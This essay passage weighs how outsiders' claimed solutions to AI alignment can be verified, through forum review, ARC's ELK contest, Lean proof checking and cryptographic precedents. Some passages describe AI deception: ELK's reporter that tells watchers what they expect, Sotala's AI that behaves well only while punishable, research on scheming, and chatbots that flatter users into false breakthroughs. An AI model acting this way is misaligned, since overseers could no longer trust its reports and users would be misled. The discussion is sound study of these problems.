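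An outsider has good reason to believe the weaknesses are real. Two competing companies and two governments said so, and all of them would look foolish if it were false. The companies also backed their claim with expensive work, moving their own systems' switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. But these aren't four independent checks, because the British agency heard about the discovery from the Americans, who heard about it from the companies, and Whitehouse didn't say whether his own staff had repeated the work. Outsiders also can't tell how serious the weaknesses are.

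Anthropic had acted differently that July, when its findings affected no system in use. It published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on HAWK, an experimental digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. Because the attack on HAWK was public, its designers were able to withdraw the scheme from the American standards process the following day.

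### Why a solution to alignment is harder to confirm

The July attacks show that some discoveries are much easier to check than others. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University and a member of CIRG, explains the difference in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). The attack on HAWK ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could watch it recover keys and sign messages. The attack on AES was only a theoretical improvement in speed. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, developed it in about a week, and according to Coin Insider, two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

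Someone who can break a signature scheme can prove it without revealing how, even to a checker who doesn't trust them. The checker creates a new pair of keys, keeps the private one, and gives the claimant the public one and a message of the checker's choice. Only the holder of the private key should be able to sign that message. If the claimant returns a valid signature, and does it again with ten new pairs of keys, the scheme is broken.

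Nobody has said whether the government tested the December findings this way. If the weaknesses only reduce the resources an attack needs, and an attack still needs too many to run, experts would have had to read the mathematics instead.

A solution to alignment can't be tested this way. One successful attack proves that a cipher is broken, but a safe design has to work in every situation a superintelligence might meet, including ones its reviewers never thought of. A confidential reviewer could run the method on today's models and search the argument for gaps. If a month's search found none, the reviewer could honestly report only that. Whitehouse could call the cryptographic discovery "valid", but nobody could responsibly say the same about a Friendly AI on similar evidence.

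A false alarm would also have done fairly little harm. Organisations were already supposed to move to post-quantum cryptography, and Britain wanted the most important systems to finish by the end of 2030, so acting on the December findings, even if they were wrong, would have meant doing some work a few years early. But if a confidentially approved alignment method turned out to be wrong after somebody had relied on it, it might be too late to do anything.

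People can also act on a warning without knowing the secret behind it. For example, a bank can replace its encryption without learning how the old kind fails. But an AI company can't use a method for building safe AI that it hasn't seen, so an author with a workable approach must eventually share it with whoever is going to build the AI, or it will be wasted. That probably means sharing it with several builders, unless the author trusts one of them to build the AI first and stay ahead.

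Secrecy may not last. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in encryption in recent months, though they didn't say whether they had found the same ones, and both warned that American labs were not the only ones doing research. Keeping the weaknesses secret for a while can still be valuable if people use the time to replace their encryption. Delaying publication of a safety method helps only if somebody uses the time to check the method or prepare a safer way of sharing it.

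### Losing the credit

Some authors keep quiet because they don't want someone else to finish their work first. A dispute in September 2026 over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, showed that this can happen within days.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked privately for about a year on whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", or predict an infinite speed, when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, they got their result on 15 August for the Euler equations, which leave out friction. A computer program verified the proof a week later. Buckmaster thought the AI-written text was horrendous and meant to rewrite it before publishing.

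OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September, the day it heard rumours that someone had solved a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these problems, which include Navier–Stokes. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the full equations, including friction, can blow up under a smooth outside force. Both sides went public within hours of each other on 8 September, Buckmaster first. According to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*, he apologised for how rough his papers were and said pressure from others had made him publish before he was ready.

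Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had got the idea of using an outside force from news of his work, because he knew of almost nobody else who was trying it. He had also been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that OpenAI denied its staff or agents had seen the pair's work before it became public, but couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. OpenAI credited the pair with solving the Euler problem independently and said it had offered to publish jointly. Buckmaster said he wasn't accusing anyone and asked for an independent investigation.

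A dated commitment on 15 August would have proved that the pair had their result by then. It wouldn't have settled the dispute, which was over where OpenAI got the idea for its own work. OpenAI accepted that the pair had solved the Euler problem themselves, and a commitment can't show what a rival has heard. Publishing the rough proof in August would have protected the pair's credit better, but it would also have shown everyone a promising route to the bigger prize.

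Live Science reports that the mathematician Terence Tao, commenting on the affair, said that even a rumour about someone's work can now set off a huge AI effort that overtakes it, and that researchers may have an incentive to stop sharing promising directions. An outsider who hints at a solution to alignment, or works one out with the help of a company's chatbot, runs the same risk of being overtaken.

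Losing credit harms the author, but it isn't an information hazard. If a large company took an outsider's sound idea and turned it into a working method for aligning AI, the outsider would have a legitimate grievance, but everyone else would be safer. So when an author refuses to publish, it matters which harm they fear. An author who mainly fears being scooped can post a complete, dated write-up under their own name today and let other people look for mistakes.

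## Forum discussion, prize contests and proposals from outsiders

People who publish a theory of alignment outside a journal often post it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Posting is free, and the first replies can arrive within hours. But nobody has to read the post, and those who do may only say whether they like it.

### How the Alignment Forum works

The AI Alignment Forum officially opened on 29 October 2018, after a trial that began in July, according to the EA Forum's entry on it. Its founders wrote in the launch announcement that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal. They now preferred a forum because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

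Only 50 to 100 researchers, mostly from established organisations, could post directly to the AI Alignment Forum. Everything they write there also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply. Members can promote an outsider's post or comment from LessWrong to the forum, and they vote on what they read. The forum's 2021 guide, *Welcome & FAQ!*, treats this voting as a form of peer review.

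The founders were right that posting on a forum is faster than peer review. NeurIPS authors waited four months for a decision in 2021, while a forum post appears at once. Forum criticism also appears below the post, where later readers can see it.

It is less clear that forum review is more comprehensive than peer review. In its first three years, the Alignment Forum collected about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or 4.5 comments per post. This average is hard to compare with the three or more reviews that a NeurIPS paper gets, because a comment can be a single line of thanks and popular posts attract a disproportionate share of comments. *An Alignment Journal*, written by that journal's founders, describes the feedback on forums as "extremely uneven and illegible". An outsider can't tell whether a post's high score came from people who checked the argument or from people who admire the author.

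### Attempts to add formal reviews

LessWrong already had an annual review, in which users nominate older posts, write assessments of them and vote. Users nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021. One of the site's developers urged alignment researchers to take part, because many people had told the team that the field needed more of a review process.

A researcher the developer had named as one of those people replied that they weren't optimistic. They agreed that a lot of alignment work was confused or stated its conclusions without arguing for them, but thought reviewers could only fix this if they reasoned better than the authors, which seemed unlikely. The researcher also expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a whole line of work was worth doing. They added that commenters on the two forums were not very good at engaging with details, and that most didn't know enough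 machine learning to judge the details of a machine learning paper.

Someone pointed out that reviewers don't have to be better than authors and only need to make different mistakes. The researcher accepted this but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

Another commenter thought academic referees mostly ask whether the details are right, while forum readers mostly ask whether the work matters. A claimed solution to alignment needs both kinds of criticism. Forum readers might argue for weeks about whether an approach is hopeless and never notice a gap in a lemma. But they might have been quicker than the referees to object to the plan behind Hibbard's 2008 article.

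Much of the good, detailed criticism stays private. One researcher gave feedback directly to authors and guessed that publishing it would take about ten times as much work, because strangers with very different backgrounds would have to be able to follow it. A reader who finds no criticism under a post therefore can't conclude that experts had none. Several people in the discussion wanted a journal with paid reviewers, and the Alignment Journal now plans to pay its reviewers.

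### Is the field closed to outsiders?

An academic who had published papers on AI safety filled in what looked like an application to join the Alignment Forum and expected a reply, but the moderators didn't answer these forms. The academic found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the forum, and predicted that other researchers would react badly to hearing that they could only take part by posting on a site about rationality and hoping that somebody noticed.

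A moderator replied that being a member was more like editing a journal than writing for it, and that anyone could post on LessWrong and get an answer there. The moderators had considered this academic for membership and decided against it. The moderator admitted that they might have a blind spot about the academic's subject, making AI systems transparent. Explaining every rejection would also take two or three full-time staff.

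In August 2021 the forum started a queue for outsiders' submissions. It promised a decision within three days and at least a one-sentence explanation for a rejection. That is much less feedback than a referee's report, but it comes quickly, and the post appears on LessWrong in the meantime. Membership remained hard to get. According to the 2021 guide, even people who do really great work on alignment for a living may not qualify.

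Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* extends the complaint to the whole field. Researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often work and live together and date each other, and many depend on the same few funders. One is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder.

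Researchers who study language processing similarly complained that newcomers working on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, ignored the main academic conferences and kept reinventing existing methods. Transformer also quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming" AIs, which secretly work against their users, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. According to the paper, researchers in both fields were liable to see what they expected. Most of the papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already thought that very powerful AI might arrive soon.

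People in the field defend its close-knit nature as efficient. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that he has to vet a stranger who applies to his team but can just message someone he knows. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI.

Hobbhahn has a good point about experiments on current models, which soon go out of date. It applies less well to a theory of how to align a superintelligence, because a correct theory should still be correct in three months. Transformer relies mainly on interviews and examples, so it doesn't establish how often good outside work goes unread.

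### A contest to break proposals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's nonprofit, tried a more demanding kind of open review in early 2022. It offered money for solutions to one carefully stated problem, and its staff looked for ways each proposed solution could fail.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, introduce the problem through the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that end with the diamond in place. But one plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must have inferred that this would happen, yet the people watching would see only a diamond.

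ARC wanted a way to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's internal calculations. The obvious method is to train it on easy cases in which people know the right answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. A "direct translator" gives the answer that the predictor's calculations imply. A "human simulator" works out and reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two agree whenever people can see what is going on, but disagree when something has fooled the camera, which is when people most need the truth.

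ARC treats research on this problem as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder then tries to repair the method, and the process repeats.

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC had already published the counterexamples it knew, along with nine features that made a case difficult. A proposal would earn $5,000 if it survived all of these, so that the judges needed a new counterexample to break it. A proposal that ARC hadn't thought of could earn $50,000 if it was promising enough or took a new idea to break. Entrants could send a rough outline and ask whether it was on the right track. In the comments, one entrant posted two outlines that ARC thought its existing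 counterexamples already covered, and asked for an explanation.

*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that 25 people sent 30 proposals in the first round, and eight of them shared $70,000. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. So about one proposal in six forced the judges to find a new counterexample, and nobody won $50,000.

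Sam Marks won a prize for an idea in which a robber keeps trying to steal the diamond while putting up a screen that shows a film of it. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and half as long as the time before on each later attempt. On the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and fits between two frames of the video.

The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so a direct translator gives almost the same answers about both. But a person watching would see the trick in the ninth video and miss it in the tenth, so the human simulator switches abruptly from reporting that the diamond is gone to reporting that it is safe. Marks proposed penalising any reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little.

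This method requires measuring how much the world has changed. The most straightforward way is to compare the predictor's internal states, assuming that similar states describe similar worlds. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" hardly changes a sentence, but it can change the description of a diamond from safe to stolen. An honest reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly, so the penalty might favour the dishonest one. ARC considered several other definitions of a small change and found none that avoided the problem.

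Other entrants wanted to reward reporters for giving more varied answers, since a direct translator's answers reflect differences that a person would miss. ARC gave these proposals only honourable mentions because it had already listed a way to break them. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to generate varied stories that all fit the video.

ARC grouped about 90% of the submissions into families and published a counterexample for each family, so losing entrants could usually find out why their kind of idea failed and check the reasoning themselves. The prizes came to about $1,400 per proposal, not counting the judges' time.

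The prizes are less reliable evidence. ARC admitted to making many fuzzy judgement calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and it didn't plan to correct mistakes. It also warned that some entries that didn't win a prize had interesting ideas. A method that fails in a possible but unlikely case might still work on every AI that people actually build. Winning a prize meant only that the known counterexamples didn't defeat a proposal, and ARC usually had a new one that did.

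The contest was open to everyone, but several winners were not outsiders, including Holden Karnofsky, Carl Shulman and MIRI's Abram Demski. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Karnofsky had encouraged others to enter and explained that ARC was mostly looking for people to hire. This may be why ARC also paid for ideas it had already considered. Most of the submissions explored such ideas.

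An earlier contest, which offered prizes for good alignment work in general, did worse. According to AI Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, entries fell from 40 in the first round to 37, 12 and then 10. The organisers blamed a lack of prestige and the time it took them to run the contest. ARC offered much more money, but it probably also helped that entrants knew exactly what they had to solve and how the judges would attack their solutions.

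Someone with a complete theory of Friendly AI couldn't have entered it unchanged in the Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) contest, because the rules asked for a training method for one specific problem. The author could still ask how the theory handles ELK's main example, in which an AI guards a diamond that people watch through a camera. If people judge the AI by what they can see, the author needs to explain why it wouldn't learn to fool the camera.

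### Three outsiders and their readers

Before the Singularity Institute changed its name in 2013, a LessWrong user suggested building an AI that was merely safe enough to use, then having it help design a properly Friendly one. The first AI would learn how people think from the internet and would simulate a group of trusted people. Whenever it considered a plan, it would show the simulated people the predicted result, and any of them could veto the plan.

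Some readers downvoted the post for its alarmist tone, and one thought it was off-topic. Another advised the author to ask why nobody was doing the obvious thing, instead of telling everyone that they had missed it. The author called the episode a disaster and complained that nobody had addressed the idea, which the author had thought was good.

The thread contains criticism, though some of it may have come later. One reader asked how the simulated people would vote and whether the AI might bribe them. Another argued that some plans would gradually change the simulated people's judgement until they approved of almost anything. The author suggested starting with easy problems and learning rules that would filter out bad plans before the simulated people saw them.

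The critic replied with invented numbers. On an easy problem, an acceptable plan might take 12 units of effort and three harmful ones 11 each, so a few rules would be enough to block them. On a hard problem, the acceptable plan might take 8,000 units, and a thousand harmful plans might each take slightly less. If the rules learned from easier problems blocked 300 of these, 700 would remain. The author still thought the filter could make harmful plans rare enough, but had already conceded that only extensive experiments could show whether the danger would grow faster than the protection. A more modest first post might have started this useful discussion sooner.

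A later author, writing on the EA Forum and LessWrong after the arrival of chatbots, claimed much more: a recipe for a provably friendly superintelligence. It rests on a strong version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. The argument runs as follows:

1. For every person there could be a machine copy that no test of a certain enormous size can distinguish from the original.
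2. An AI is friendly if it leads to the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as leaving people in charge would.
3. Imagine replacing everyone in the world with their copies, one at a time, starting at the top.
4. If any replacement made a detectable difference to the world, the rest of the world would have worked as a test that distinguished the copy from the person, which contradicts the first premise.

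The complete set of copies would therefore run the world just as people would have done, and would count as friendly.

The step from each replacement to all of them is one weak point. Unless the copies are exact, each might change the chance of some disaster by an amount too small to detect. If that amount were one in a billion, eight billion replacements could add up to certainty. To keep the total below one in a thousand, each copy could change the chance by no more than about one in eight trillion. The second premise is also permissive, because an AI that started a nuclear war would count as friendly if people were about to start the same war. The author offered a second definition that compares the AI with the best possible human team, but the proof for that definition also replaces people one at a time.

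Even if the proof worked, it would show only that such copies could exist. The author left open how to build and check them, and acknowledged that somebody might build a more dangerous kind of AI first. The EA Forum copy of the post received no comments, so readers there had no help in spotting these limitations.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who had written with Ben Goertzel, attacked other people's arguments in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. His targets were Yudkowsky's smiley-face story and stories in which an AI that is supposed to make people happy puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. He argued that both require an AI clever enough to overpower humanity, and that such an AI would know its own reasoning can go wrong. To go ahead while everybody shouted that its plan was a mistake, it would have to ignore overwhelming evidence.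 An AI that did this would presumably have done it throughout its development, and so could never have become so clever.

A commenter gave the usual reply that if programmers want one thing but write code that makes the AI pursue another, a superintelligence would realise what they had meant but have no reason to care. Loosemore called this a classic mistake and said the commenter was writing as if the essay did not exist. When another commenter accused him of using "benevolence" in two senses, he replied that the comment didn't merit his time.

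Kaj Sotala, who had made MIRI's case in earlier posts and papers, eventually agreed with Loosemore on one important point. Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, says he understood the point only after long discussions in a Facebook group. Loosemore's point was that programmers would test an AI on many ordinary requests before giving it any power. An AI that took "make people happy" as an order for dopamine drips would also misunderstand requests to move a block or write a sonnet, and its programmers would notice. Sotala agreed that the standard stories about such AIs were misleading.

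He then separated two claims that he thought an earlier paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm had conflated. The first is that an AI can be dangerous without hating anyone, simply by not caring about something people value. The second is that it is extremely hard to make an AI care about the right things, even if its designers try. Sotala thought the stories supported only the first claim.

Sotala still defended a weaker version of the second claim, that an AI might understand human values perfectly but follow them only while people could punish it. He had once talked to someone with very little emotional empathy, who had long believed that crying was a social strategy but had still been popular and even charming. An AI could likewise pass every test of good behaviour while having quite different values.

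Loosemore was therefore right that a capable AI would probably understand what people mean, as today's language models mostly do, but his essay didn't refute the commenter's valid point that understanding is not the same as caring. Sotala had once thought that humanity's best minds would probably fail to solve the problem as a whole even if they all worked on it, but he came to think they would probably succeed if they were careful.

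The essay pleased at least one reader who had given up on such conversations. Sotala (2015), in *New essay summarizing some of my latest thoughts on AI safety*, quotes this reader's complaint that people from MIRI had tended to steer discussions towards "bizarre, pointless irrelevancies". Loosemore's case is also a warning for readers, because his tone and sweeping conclusion made it easy to dismiss a good point. It took a patient insider to extract that point, and outsiders can't count on such help.

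### Breakthroughs written with chatbots

Since 2025, patient readers have had far more proposals from outsiders to read. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, September 2025) described a growing number of people who wrongly believed they had made a major discovery with the help of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The supposed discoveries were often about AI, physics or consciousness. Typically, the chatbot had confirmed the breakthrough during a long conversation, and the person had no peer-reviewed work in the field. Words such as "recursive", "fractal" and "quantum" were common.

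Chatbots tend to agree with their users and know a lot of science, so their praise can be very convincing. One writer discussing the problem made what they called a wild guess that chatbots had multiplied the number of people who believe in a false breakthrough by about ten. If one claim in a thousand was sound before, and the number of sound claims stayed the same, about one in ten thousand would be sound now.

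"Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong", a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, responds to readers who wanted to share AI-assisted results that journals and arXiv's moderators wouldn't acknowledge. The title makes sense if people with sound results mostly find another audience before they write to a blogger.

LessWrong responded with a 2025 policy that barred first-time authors from using any AI-written text. According to an archived copy of the policy, the site asked established users to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted writing, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post. They also had to leave out anything they couldn't verify or didn't understand.

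In 2026 LessWrong began requiring authors to put AI-written text in marked blocks. Its software already rejected new users' posts that scored too high on an AI-writing detector, and the moderators extended this to established users and lowered the threshold. The EA Forum (2026) has instead been testing automatic labels since July, based on a detector's score. It had previously asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some did so unnecessarily, and others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming they had edited it heavily.

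Preprint archives changed their rules too. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv may suspend authors for a year if a paper contains clear proof that nobody checked the AI's output, such as invented references or a leftover note from the AI telling the author to fill in the real numbers. According to TechCrunch, a suspended author must afterwards get each paper accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before posting it on arXiv. The Alignment Journal asks for a preprint before it reviews a paper, so such an author would have to use another archive.

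Cohen (2026), the director of the social science archive SocArXiv, explains that the archive turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, including theories about AI's future, to relieve its moderators. During those months, it would probably have turned away a theory of alignment even if the theory was sound.

Some users objected to LessWrong's rules. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member expressed surprise at how many posts the moderators had rejected as AI-written and worried about borderline cases. Another user complained that anyone who used AI to do good alignment research would now also have to persuade people to read it despite its origin. A defender of the rules told critics to look through the list of rejected posts and decide whether they wanted to read more like them.

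The critics are right that a detector can't tell whether an argument is sound. AI agents have already proved important new theorems, so nobody can reasonably dismiss an idea just because an AI produced it. But a chatbot can write a thirty-page theory in minutes, and a volunteer may need a day to find the mistake. The moderators need a quick filter, and an outsider can pass this one by writing in their own words.

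### Tests for authors to try first

eggsyntax advises authors to begin by showing the work to a leading AI model that has never discussed it with them, preferably from a new account. They should ask for a critical assessment without revealing that the work is theirs, and decide how much weight to give the answer before they see it. If the answer is unfavourable, they shouldn't take it back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain the criticism away.

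This test takes only a few minutes, and a specific objection can save months of work. A favourable answer is weaker evidence, because two chatbots trained on much the same text may miss the same mistake.

The next test is to state a precise hypothesis, design an experiment that could prove it wrong, publish the prediction in advance and then run the experiment. A commenter called this the weakest part of the advice, since plenty of good science involves no new hypothesis or experiment. The commenter would ask whether the author knows the current state of the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but feared that people with false breakthroughs would use any exception as an excuse to skip the test.

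The commenter's questions are probably more useful for a theory of Friendly AI, because nobody can run the decisive experiment on a superintelligence. An author can find the best-known objections to similar designs and answer them in writing. They can also act as ARC's breaker and look for one possible situation in which their own proposal fails. If the theory includes a smaller claim about existing models, they should also test that claim experimentally.

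Eggsyntax suggests asking other people only after that. The author should write the shortest and clearest version they can, link to the AI's assessment and any test results, and politely ask for feedback. Telling readers at length how important the idea is makes them less likely to take it seriously.

Even a careful author may get no reply. Another person wrote to experts about an idea that combined several fields. None of them replied, and the person didn't want to post the idea publicly in case it was good. This person decided to write it up as a paper for peer review, because referees would have to make an honest attempt to evaluate it.

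## Proofs and experiments that others can check

An author who can't get any expert to respond can sometimes support a claim without one. If the claim is a theorem, the author can write the proof in a formal language and have a computer check every step, and anyone who doubts it can run the same check. If the claim is about how an AI behaves, other people can repeat the experiment. In both cases, people can check the claim before a journal publishes it, and the author's reputation matters little.

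### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs in a form that a computer can check. A program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions and earlier results. It applies the same rules whether the author is a professor, an amateur or an AI. It also checks the whole proof, while a conference referee may never read the proofs in a paper's appendix.

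When software such as Lean checks a proof, someone still has to read the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives an example. Two lines of code state that if n is at least 3, then a^n + b^n never equals c^n for any natural numbers a, b and c. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and cannot be proved. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is harder to catch, because Lean will accept the proof.

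In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, of the 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper, but a reader could easily think the code proved the conjecture.

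The code and the paper can also contain different proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found this in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Hansen thought the code solved the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two proofs. In that case the theorem holds, but the machine check is not evidence for the argument in the paper.

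Lean can have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes one that the security company found in how Lean slices text. For a one-character slice at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, while its compiled code gave the whole original. Together, these results imply that an empty text is not empty, and anything follows from a contradiction. The company used this to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, with blue ticks beside them.

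The bug was outside the kernel, and a reader could have caught the trick by having Lean list the axioms the proof used. The list had an extra entry, showing that the proof relied on the compiler as well as the kernel. Lean's developers merged the first fix about three hours after the report. The kernel has also had a bug, so it makes sense to check the proof of an important theorem with several kernels written by different people.

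Checking a proof by computer isn't always easy. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend the author a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of determining whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. Each condition specifies a value for each of three variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that, for some constant c greater than zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Hundreds of studies relied on the hypothesis.

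An OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2 to the power of n × (log log n)/√(log n), leaving out constants and a smaller factor. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any positive c, the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. This refutes the hypothesis, but the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when n is 65,536 and still a half when n is about 10^77, and nobody is going to solve puzzles of that size.

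According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI said that its model found a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) on 16 October and that Lean verified it the next day. OpenAI published the proof on 26 October, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Fortnow hadn't checked OpenAI's proof, but thought it was safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". By late November there was an even simpler refutation, which Cook (2026) described on a mathematics blog in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. By contrast, experts needed years to work through Perelman's preprints.

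The simpler proofs are useful evidence even after a machine check. O'Donnell and Kintali started from a published idea, so their proofs aren't independent discoveries. But a mathematician has to understand an argument to rebuild it, and would probably notice if it proved something slightly different from the claim in the title. Lean can't detect that mismatch, but it checks the last steps of a long proof as reliably as the first, so the two checks are unlikely to miss the same mistake.

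Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a long-standing sceptic of the hypothesis, agreed to lead an independent review but warned that nobody should treat their involvement as certification. Paturi told AFP, in an interview that appears in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that a company's announcement can't replace the community's assessment. It was reasonable to want that assessment, but by then there was little doubt that the theorem was true, so the community was mostly assessing what it meant.

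A reader could accept every line of the proof and still greatly overestimate its consequences. Fortnow points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for the Travelling Salesman problem (the problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities), because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Results that other researchers derived from the hypothesis have lost their support, but they may still be true.

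### Five physicists and a million lines of code

Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions are very accurate, but mathematicians wanted a proof that the quantum version is well defined without approximations. That proof is the first half of a Millennium Prize problem. The second half is to prove the mass gap, which means that the theory predicts no massless particles.

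OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of the Yang-Mills problem on 26 October and gave the material to a committee of five physicists. The committee could leave the logic to Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee's statement of 3 November, explains that its members were checking whether the definitions and the statement of the problem matched the standard ones. A week later they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the code ran to about a million lines, and that the committee did "not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. They were still right to accept the theorem, because Lean had checked the whole proof.

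Douglas and colleagues wrote on 25 November that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, and the proof passed those too. Their work was necessary because confirming only that the code ran would have verified a true theorem that was weaker than the claim OpenAI had announced.

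The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on. Mint traces the techniques to Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University, who developed them in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the prize problem, thought ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. Poor credit makes the proof harder to understand, because readers don't know which older papers would help them, though it doesn't make the theorem false.

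In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argued that OpenAI had not proved the right thing. He quoted the official description, which excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further properties of the theory, and said OpenAI's proof was of that kind. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the description with Witten, was on the committee that accepted the proof, so Woit is probably wrong about whether it counts. But the disagreement is entirely about what "exists" should mean, so running the code again would not settle it.

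An outsider can face the same difficulty without a committee's help. In July 2025, Washburn asked Lean's online community for feedback on a proof of both halves of the Yang–Mills problem (*New Member*, 2025). The 9,250 lines of code contained no added axioms and no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean. They derived everything from four constants in Washburn's own framework, Recognition Science. The final theorem states that something exists that meets a condition named "is_pure_su3_ym", but Lean's kernel can't check whether that condition describes the theory physicists use. Sixteen months later, Witten still guessed that a solution to the mass gap was "pretty far off". Anyone who receives a machine-checked solution to alignment from a stranger should check the definitions first.

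### Provably secure systems that people broke

In 2012, Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai's worry about safety proofs, which Dai was comparing with proofs in cryptography. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) collects several cases where such proofs didn't protect anyone.

In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that reading messages in his encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number, which means finding the primes that multiply to give it. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so the guarantee rested on an assumption. Ron Rivest soon found a more immediate problem, which was that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a text of the attacker's choice.

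A small example shows how the attack works. Let n be 77, or 7 × 11. To encrypt a number in Rabin's system, you square it and keep the remainder after dividing by n. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and keeps the remainder, 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the user's machine can't determine which one the attacker started with. Suppose it decrypts 23 as 32. The attacker subtracts 10 to get 22, looks for the largest number that divides both 22 and 77, and finds 11. That is one of the secret primes, and the attacker can now read anything encrypted with this n. If the machine had returned 45, the attacker would have found 7 the same way. Neither 10 nor 67 would reveal a prime, but the attacker can try again.

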